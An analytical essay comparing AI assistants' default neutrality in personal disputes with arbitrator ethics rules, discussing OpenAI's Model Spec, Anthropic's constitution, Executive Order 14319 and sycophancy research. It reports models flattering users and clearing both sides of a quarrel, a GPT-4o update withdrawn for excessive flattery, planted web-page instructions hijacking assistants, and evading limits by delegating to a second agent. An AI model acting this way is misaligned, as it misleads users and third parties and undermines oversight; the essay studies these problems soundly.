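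The distinction between open advocacy and a supposedly impartial verdict is harder to apply when the roles overlap.

Marcus cancels a vacation too late, and he and his partner Nina lose a $900 deposit. They agree to ask his assistant who should bear the loss, and each types in an account. Nina doesn't know that the assistant has stored two years of Marcus's conversations, including complaints about her spending, so the choice is less joint than it looks. Like the subcontractor in *Commonwealth Coatings*, she is unaware of the decision-maker's past dealings with the other party.

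Justice White's remedy in that case was disclosure, and it would work here. Marcus can tell Nina what the assistant has stored and start a fresh session without that information. If she still wants to go ahead, her consent is informed, and it hardly matters who pays for the subscription. A couple at home will not put up with a tribunal's formalities, so the assistant's own duty to disclose should be light. It could meet that duty by showing one sentence when an answer meant for two people draws on one person's history.

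Marcus and Nina may not want a verdict. The Code tells arbitrators not to act as mediators unless all the parties ask them to. Marcus's assistant could likewise offer to help them work out a split, but Nina is entitled to refuse a compromise that only Marcus wants.

Suppose a warehouse manager has twelve complaints from employees, has time to investigate three this month, and chooses an AI system to rank them. The employees did not choose the system, cannot replace it, and have no one taking part on their behalf. The ranking is not legally binding, but it determines which complaints have to wait.

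The manager could have ranked the complaints herself, and nobody would have expected her to get the employees' consent, so there is good reason to let her set the criteria. If she puts safety before parking, the system should follow her instruction and apply it evenly to all the employees. But suppose one complaint is about how she assigns shifts, and she tells the system to place it last. Somebody else should handle that complaint, because her authority to set priorities does not make her a suitable judge of a complaint against herself. Chief Judge Desmond raised a similar objection to Dr. Baehr's judging a decision that Baehr had helped to make.

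A consent clause in the employment contract would not solve the problem, because an employee who needs the job has little choice about signing. The manager's description of the ranking also matters. Employees know whom to question if she calls it her own decision, but calling it the computer's objective finding gives her choices undeserved authority.

A negotiation between two companies' AI agents is the easiest of the three cases, even though both agents are partisan and no neutral is present. Suppose a restaurant chain will pay up to $50 a case for napkins, and a supplier will accept as little as $40. Neither agent can impose a price on the other company, and if they fail to agree, both companies can look elsewhere. Each company also expects the other's agent to be loyal.

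A default of neutrality could harm one side if only that side's agent followed it. The chain's agent might reveal the $50 limit and propose $45 as fair, while the supplier's agent kept quiet about its $40 floor and held out for $49. A company faces the same disadvantage when the arbitrator it appoints is neutral and the other side's is not.

The lack of a neutral decider matters more after the deal. According to National Law Review's *AAA Launches AI Ambassador Program as Dispute Resolution Enters the Agentic Era*, AI agents increasingly spend money and accept terms that no person reviews at the time, so the usual records of a contract may be incomplete. The AAA supports an open standard, the Legal Context Protocol, that takes a cryptographic fingerprint of the terms (a short code that stops matching if anyone alters the text) and ties it to the payment. The parties can also record which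 law governs and how they prefer to resolve disputes. The protocol does not settle whether the terms are enforceable, but it would let the two companies bargain through loyal agents and name a neutral decider in advance.

A café owner who negotiates with the supplier's agent by herself is in a weaker position. She may mistake it for a helpful shop assistant and tell it the most she can pay. The supplier should make clear that the agent works for the supplier. Partisanship between the two companies is acceptable because both expect it, but she won't expect it unless she is told.

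### Whether an assistant should be loyal like a lawyer

Alan's assistant may seem more like a lawyer than an arbitrator. He chooses it, pays for it and can dismiss it. Other people know that it works for him, and they can get assistants of their own. If it held back out of fairness to Beth while her lawyer fought for her, he would be worse off for having trusted it. On this view, an assistant should be loyal by default, and courts and arbitrators can be the neutral parties.

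The argument is right about advocates, and drafting and negotiating are among the most obvious uses of an assistant, but it is only partly right about advisers. A lawyer who assures Alan that a weak case is strong is not being loyal to him, because Alan will suffer the consequences. An adviser should therefore pursue the user's interests but assess the dispute as impartially as a neutral would.

The comparison between AI assistants and lawyers doesn't hold when the assistant is asked for a verdict, because lawyers do not ordinarily decide their own clients' disputes. A lawyer who accepts an appointment as an arbitrator is subject to the Code like anyone else and is presumed neutral, however strongly she argues for clients in her other work. An AI assistant can switch from advocate to judge within a minute, without an appointment to mark the change.

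The default should therefore depend on the role, but the assistant often cannot tell which role it has. When Alan types "Who's right, me or the roofer?", he may want private advice or something to send to Beth. A balanced answer suits both purposes. If he wanted an argument for his side, he can ask for one in his next message. A slanted answer is harder to correct once Beth has relied on it. Canon IX's rule for doubtful cases rests on the same reasoning.

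The assistant could also ask Alan what he wants. The AAA did something similar in July, when it fixed a fault that had made a binding award the default in its AI Arbitrator. Users now have to choose between a binding and a non-binding award. That makes sense for a $2,500 filing, but people who consult an assistant many times a day would soon tire of such questions.

A balanced default will not stop Alan from ordering a verdict in his favor and hiding the order from Beth, as a defender of loyalty could point out. It protects Beth only from a slant that Alan did not ask for. Preventing deliberate deception requires a limit that Alan cannot lift by himself, such as having the AI refuse to describe a verdict he dictated as impartial. Such a limit would barely restrict an honest user, who could still send the same arguments in a letter under his own name.

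## Default neutrality in the rules for AI assistants and in their behavior

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each publish a document on how their models should behave. Both documents include a default of neutrality, and the US government sets a similar default for companies that sell it AI models. All three let somebody ask for a partisan answer, much as the 2004 Code allows partisan arbitrators. But Canon IX requires everyone to agree, while Alan, the homeowner withholding $20,000 from his roofer, Beth, can usually get a partisan answer from an assistant on his own.

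### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of the behavior it wants from its models. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version on October 29, 2026. By default, a model should approach questions objectively. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users and developers (the companies that build products on OpenAI's models) may explicitly ask for a particular perspective. The model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear.

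This default is part of what OpenAI calls the chain of command. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gave every instruction one of five levels of authority. Nobody can override root rules, and only OpenAI can change system rules. Developers' instructions rank third and users' fourth. Guidelines rank last, and even a hint can override them. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

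The rule on objectivity is stronger than a guideline. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists it among the user-level rules of an earlier version of the Spec, and only an explicit instruction can override a user-level rule. The model may argue Alan's side if he types "argue my side," but otherwise it should assess his quarrel with Beth objectively, even if he has spent two years complaining about contractors. OpenAI's rule is stricter than the Code's, because Canon IX lets an arbitrator infer permission to be partisan from past dealings or trade custom.

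The distinction may be hard to apply, because OpenAI also wants its models to use what they know about a person. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example from the new text in which a model comparing job offers may take account of a user's earlier remark that he values predictable hours, as long as it makes that assumption visible and lets him correct it. That remark is about what the user wants from a job, whereas Alan's complaints about contractors are about what other people deserve. Using them to judge Beth's work would treat his prejudice as evidence.

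Beth has no place in the chain of command. Under the 2025 text, quoted material carries no authority. If Alan pastes in an email from Beth that ends "please judge this fairly," the model should treat her request as information and need not obey it. OpenAI has a good reason for this rule, because without it anyone could take over a user's assistant by planting instructions on a web page. But the rule also means that Beth, who has the most to lose from a slanted verdict, cannot insist on a neutral one, although she could under Canon IX.

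Root rules cover matters such as weapons capable of mass casualties, but not objectivity. In the earlier version, Mowshowitz also listed "Do not lie" as user-level, so a user could lift it, for instance to play a bluffing game. A forged inspection report meant for Beth would have had to fall under the separate rule against facilitating illicit behavior.

OpenAI has been firmer with developers. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* reported that developers could give the AI a specialized role but could not pretend it was neutral while secretly pushing an agenda. A developer who broke OpenAI's policies could lose access to its models. The ban on feigned neutrality is almost exactly the limit Beth needs, but it was written to protect users from developers, and Alan is the user in her dispute.

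### Anthropic's constitution

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, compares Claude's position to that of "a judge, a mediator, or a civil servant," who serves people across deep moral and political divides. By default, Claude should offer balanced information on contested questions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and generally keep its opinions on hot-button issues to itself. It should also be able to make the best case for a view in terms that people who hold it would accept.

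Anthropic limits this reticence to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Claude should state clear facts plainly, even if some people dislike them, because the default does not justify "false balance." An arbitrator's neutrality has the same limit, since she may not favor a party but must decide the dispute, and one side usually has the better case.

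Operators, Anthropic's name for the businesses that build on Claude, can adjust the default, and users can adjust it further within the limits an operator sets. A debate-training company, for example, could have Claude write one-sided speeches. Anthropic does not count this as dishonest, because its honesty rules apply only to sincere assertions, and everyone involved knows that a debate speech is an exercise.

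Honesty is much harder to displace. Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, including with true statements chosen to mislead. This rule is not on Anthropic's short list of absolute prohibitions, but the company describes it as close to one. Because it covers anyone Claude interacts with, Claude owes Beth the truth if it negotiates with her on Alan's behalf, much as a partisan arbitrator owes her colleagues the truth. It is less clear what Claude owes Beth when Alan asks for a paragraph and pastes it into his own letter, since Claude never interacts with her.

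### Executive Order 14319

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, in July 2025. The order applies to large language models that federal agencies buy. It requires these models to be truthful when users ask for facts, to acknowledge uncertainty, and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favor ideological dogmas. Its example of a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion.

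The order also has a rule for opting out. A developer may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless the end user prompted those judgments or can readily see them. A federal speechwriter may therefore ask for a partisan speech, and a vendor may supply a model with a declared slant. The order forbids a hidden slant, which the Code's disclosure rules also guard against.

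The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing, issued the implementing guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procurement policies. Vendors must supply documentation such as an acceptable use policy and a summary of how the model works, and must give users a way to report outputs that break the principles. If a vendor does not comply and does not fix the problem, the agency can end the contract, and the vendor must then pay to remove the model.

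These sanctions are stronger than anything in the Code, but they serve the agency that bought the model. If an official at a benefits office tells an assistant to emphasize the reasons for denial when summarizing a disputed claim, the order does not forbid the slant, because it came from the end user. The claimant would have to rely on other law.

### The defaults compared with the 2004 Code

| Feature | 2004 Code | Model Spec | Claude's constitution | Executive Order 14319 |
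|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption | All three arbitrators are neutral | The model approaches questions objectively | Claude is balanced on contested questions and plain about settled facts | Models that agencies buy are truthful and nonpartisan |
| Who can displace it | All parties, by agreement, rules or shared custom; also the law | One user or developer, explicitly | The operator, and the user within the operator's limits | The end user by asking, or the vendor by making the slant readily visible |
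| Disclosure of status | To both parties and the other arbitrators, by the first meeting | Mainly to the user, such as assumptions drawn from memory | Mainly through honesty toward anyone Claude deals with | From the vendor to the agency |
| Doubtful cases | Serve as a neutral | Stay objective until someone asks otherwise; clarify if needed | Keep the default and judge what the person most plausibly wants | Acknowledge uncertainty about facts |
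| Honesty after opting out | No knowingly untrue or misleading statements to the other arbitrators | Partly open to change by the user; root rules remain | Nearly absolute for sincere assertions | Truthful answers to factual questions |

The largest difference is in the second row, though it matters only when the user wants a judgment to show to somebody else.

The AI rules come close to the Code in how they handle doubtful cases. Under the new Model Spec, according to Mowshowitz, the model should cover all plausible readings of an ambiguous request if it can and ask for clarification as needed. His main complaint is that many of the worked examples have obvious answers and so give little help with hard cases. Alan's question, "Who's right, me or the roofer?", would be a better example than most.

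### A rule modeled on Canons IX and X

A rule for AI assistants that borrowed from the two canons might have four parts:

1. An assistant that judges between people treats them evenly unless everyone it is judging has agreed to something else. A user may still ask for advocacy alone.
2. An assistant that deals directly with another person on a user's behalf tells that person at the start whom it is acting for.
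3. If the assistant cannot tell whether the user wants a judgment or an argument, it gives a balanced answer.
4. An assistant arguing for one side may choose what to emphasize, but it may not knowingly state a falsehood or present the argument as an impartial finding. The user cannot waive this part.

The second part adds the most to the existing rules. Before negotiating with Beth, Alan's assistant would have to tell her that it was an AI system working for him, but it would not have to reveal what he had told it. Canon X makes the same distinction for a partisan arbitrator's private talks. This disclosure takes only one sentence at the start of a negotiation, and it would also have protected the café owner who mistook her supplier's agent for a shop assistant.

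The rule is much weaker if Alan copies a verdict and sends it himself. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that a model working inside another company's product cannot determine how its messages relate to what an end user sees. It has even less information about whether someone will forward them. The model could state in every verdict that it had received only one account, but Alan could delete that line. An arbitrator, by contrast, makes her disclosure directly to the other side. A link to the complete conversation would be harder to alter than copied text, but Beth would have to know to ask for it.

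Alan might also try to get around the fourth part by having one AI agent write the argument and another certify it as neutral. According to Mowshowitz, the new Model Spec includes a note that a model should not evade restrictions through delegation or indirect action. The proposed rule would need a similar provision.

Competition is a bigger obstacle than drafting. In 2025 OpenAI justified giving developers broad latitude by arguing that those who restricted users excessively would lose out in an open market. That reasoning works for users, who can leave. Beth is not a customer, so a company has no commercial incentive to protect her and may lose Alan to a more obliging assistant if it does. This was less of a problem for the arbitration rules, because every company that appoints an arbitrator also has to face the one its opponent appoints. People who use assistants will sometimes be in Beth's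 position too, but they are less likely to think of that when choosing a subscription.

### Whether assistants already favor the user

A written default of neutrality has little effect if models favor the user without being asked. Myra Cheng and colleagues tested eleven models for this in *ELEPHANT* (2025), a study of what they call social sycophancy, which means protecting a user's self-image more than the situation justifies. The models responded to requests for advice and to posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. On average, the models protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more often than human respondents did, including in posts that described clear wrongdoing by the user.

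Another experiment by Cheng and colleagues comes closest to the problem of the party-appointed arbitrator. They varied which party was asking, much as Puig and Strezhnev had varied which party appointed the arbitrator. They gave each model both sides of conflicts from the forum, with the user as the wronged party in one version and as the person at fault in the other. In 48 percent of cases, the models told both people that they were not in the wrong.

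The 48 percent figure is strong evidence that the models' verdicts were unreliable, but it probably overstates their favor toward users. A model that rarely blames anyone would also clear both people. If a model cleared 70 percent of the people it judged, regardless of who was asking and independently from one version of a dispute to the next, it would clear both sides in 49 percent of cases (0.7 × 0.7) without favoring users. To separate favor from leniency, researchers should also ask the model the same question as an outsider. If it blames Alan when a neighbor asks but clears him when he asks for himself, leniency does not explain the difference.

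The experimenters also needed a standard of fault, and they used the majority view on the forum. Reddit users who choose to judge strangers may be harsher than most people. That would affect the 45-point comparison with humans more than the two-sided comparison, where a model's answers contradict each other regardless of the majority view.

Cheng and colleagues then studied how such answers affect people, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They first found that eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than humans did. In two experiments, they randomly gave 1,604 participants either a sycophantic AI response or a more balanced one. One experiment used written scenarios. In the other, participants talked with a model about a conflict from their own lives. A version published in *Science* in March 2026 added a third experiment,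 bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

People who got the sycophantic response became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize or repair the relationship. In the live conversations, their conviction was about 25 percent higher and their willingness to make amends about 10 percent lower. Participants reported these attitudes just after a single conversation, so the results do not show how many later refused to apologize. But because participants were randomly assigned, the difference is unlikely to come from stubborn people seeking out flattering assistants.

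Participants nevertheless preferred the sycophantic answers that misled them. They rated these answers about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were about 13 percent more willing to use it again. Developers adjust their models partly based on which answers people rate highly, so training can encourage a model to please its users, much as the hope of reappointment can encourage an arbitrator to please the appointing party. Cheng and colleagues found in *ELEPHANT* that the preference data used for this purpose rewarded social sycophancy.

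A model's behavior can depart from its written rules, as OpenAI found in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reported that the Spec released that February called for models to be a "firm sounding board" rather than a source of empty praise. In April, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it made the model excessively flattering. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem.

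The experiments used models available by 2025, so the rates they found may be too high for today's models. OpenAI is still working on the problem. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces an October 29 notice that GPT-6 would use less flattering language in ChatGPT for people on the free and Go plans. The main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers did not change. The notice included no measurements and concerned tone, so an assistant could stop telling Alan that his question is insightful and still decide in his favor every time.

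### The same quarrel from both sides

A test of a model's neutrality in Alan and Beth's dispute needs a question that the model can't answer to the satisfaction of both. "Was I wrong?" is a poor choice because the model can tell each of them no in separate conversations. "How much of the last $20,000 should Alan pay?" is better because each dollar goes to either Alan or Beth.

The tester puts the contract, photographs of the leak and both people's accounts in a single file. The user is Alan in one conversation and Beth in another, and everything else stays the same. The table gives invented results for four models.

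| Model | Alan should pay, when Alan asks | Alan should pay, when Beth asks | Gap | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 | No favor toward the user |
| B | $6,000 | $17,000 | $11,000 | Favors the user |
| C | $4,000 | $4,000 | $0 | No favor toward the user, but possibly biased toward homeowners |
| D | $14,000 | $9,000 | −$5,000 | Leans against the user |

Model B would decide for Alan or Beth, whichever asked first. Model D would decide against whoever asked first, so neither of them could trust it with their own case. A developer might introduce this fault by training a model too hard against flattery.

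Model C passes the test because it gives both people the same answer, but it may always side with homeowners, which the test would not detect. To check for this, the tester could reverse the roles across many disputes or ask experienced builders what a fair payment would be.

One conversation on each side is not enough, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose they typically differ from their average by $3,000 (the standard deviation). With one answer from each side, the gap between the two would have a standard deviation of about $4,200 from chance alone, so a $2,000 gap could easily be due to chance. With 25 answers from each side, the standard deviation of the gap between the averages falls to 3,000 × √(2/25), or about $850, and a $2,000 gap would be reasonably good evidence of favor.

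In real life Alan and Beth would not submit the same file. He would write that she botched the flashing around the chimney, and she would write that he ordered the cheaper material against her advice. A neutral judge may properly reach different conclusions from different evidence, so the tester should run a second version in which each person submits only their own account. If the gap is $2,000 with the shared file and $11,000 with separate accounts, most of the larger gap comes from the one-sided accounts and how the model responded to them.

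In that second version, the model can still point out which facts it has only on Alan's word, give a range instead of a single figure, and ask what Beth would say about the flashing. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) records that the company clarified in August how models should handle false or unsupported premises. "She botched the flashing" is an unsupported premise until somebody inspects the roof. An assistant that handled it well would narrow the gap between the separate accounts even without hearing the other side.

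### Tests of political even-handedness

Developers have worked more on measuring neutrality between political camps than between people in a dispute. Anthropic's *Measuring Political Bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. One prompt in a pair might ask for an essay supporting the Democrats' health policy, and the other for an essay supporting the Republicans'. A second model then judged whether both requests got equally thorough and willing help.

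Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97 percent of pairs, Grok 4 in 96, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94, GPT-5 in 89 and Llama 4 in 66. The first four are too close to rank. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses, which is a weakness because Claude models were being tested, although Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 scored higher than both Claude models. Anthropic released the prompts and grading instructions so that others could repeat the test.

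For *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI tested its models with about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording on each topic that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. It looked for signs of bias such as the model offering political opinions as its own or taking up the user's indignation. The models stayed close to objective on neutral questions but showed bias more often on emotionally charged ones. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 showed about 30 percent less bias than earlier models, and estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 real ChatGPT responses showed any. That estimate depends on OpenAI's own definition of bias and on how many users ask about politics.

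The two tests measure different things. Anthropic's prompts mostly ask for help with one side, so a high score means a model is an equally good advocate for both. The equivalent in arbitration would be a panel whose two partisan members were equally able, so a high score doesn't show that the model would make a good third arbitrator. OpenAI's charged questions are closer to Alan's situation, because the user shows which answer he wants without asking for it, and they produced more bias.

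A model could therefore do well on Anthropic's test and still tell both Alan and Beth that they were right. Developers who publish scores for political even-handedness could also test private disputes from both sides with little extra work. That score would be more useful to most people, because they are more likely to consult an assistant about a landlord or a sister than about a tariff.

### Contested questions and the provider's own values

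Some critics doubt that neutrality means anything on contested questions. If a user asks whether abortion should be legal, the assistant has to decide which positions to present and whose vocabulary to use, and a partisan on either side may regard an even split as a concession to the other. There is also no neutral way to decide which questions are contested. If an assistant treats a question as open, people who think the evidence has settled it will accuse the assistant of false balance.

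This is a serious problem for a general rule of objectivity, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has solved it. It is a smaller problem in a dispute between two people, where neutrality can mean giving the same answer whoever asks. A tester can check that without knowing the right answer. Under the Code's similarly modest standard, an arbitrator may have views from experience on general issues likely to arise in a case, but she may not have prejudged the specific questions she has to decide. An assistant may likewise hold that roofers should normally repair leaks at their own expense, as long as it has not already decided that Beth caused this one.

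That reply is not an adequate defense of Model C, whose general views favor homeowners so consistently that any given roofer has little chance. The two-sided test cannot identify the point at which a general view becomes a prejudgment.

A related objection is that a provider's idea of neutrality carries its own values. In the latest Model Spec, OpenAI retired most of its detailed guidance on style, along with, by Mowshowitz's account, whole sections that told the model to love humanity and be curious. He objected that loving humanity is not a matter of style. Whether or not he is right, OpenAI had to decide which instructions expressed values and which concerned only style. The executive order is open to the same objection, since it demands neutrality but its only example of dogma is one political side's cause.

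Few outsiders have a say in these choices. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers around the world now publish model specs with little independent guidance on how to write them. Interested insiders also wrote the 2004 Code, but international lawyers could send the draft back and insurance lawyers could keep an exception. A roofer has no comparable way to object to how ChatGPT judges roofers.

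Defenders can answer that every default reflects somebody's values, including a default of agreeing with the user, and that publishing a default at least lets people see what it is. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes roughly this case, saying that a core reason for the Spec is that more people should be able to understand and help shape AI. The claim has some substance, since Mowshowitz was able to compare the October text with its predecessor line by line and complain about what had been removed. A user who dislikes OpenAI's idea of objectivity can also ask for another perspective or use a different company's model.

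The answer is weaker for the person on the other side of a dispute, who did not choose the model and may never see the conversation. Publication also helps only to the extent that models behave as described, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (2026) reports that OpenAI concedes its current models do not fully do so. Beth would benefit more from an independent body that ran both sides of a few hundred ordinary quarrels through each new model and published the gaps than from another revision of the published guidelines.
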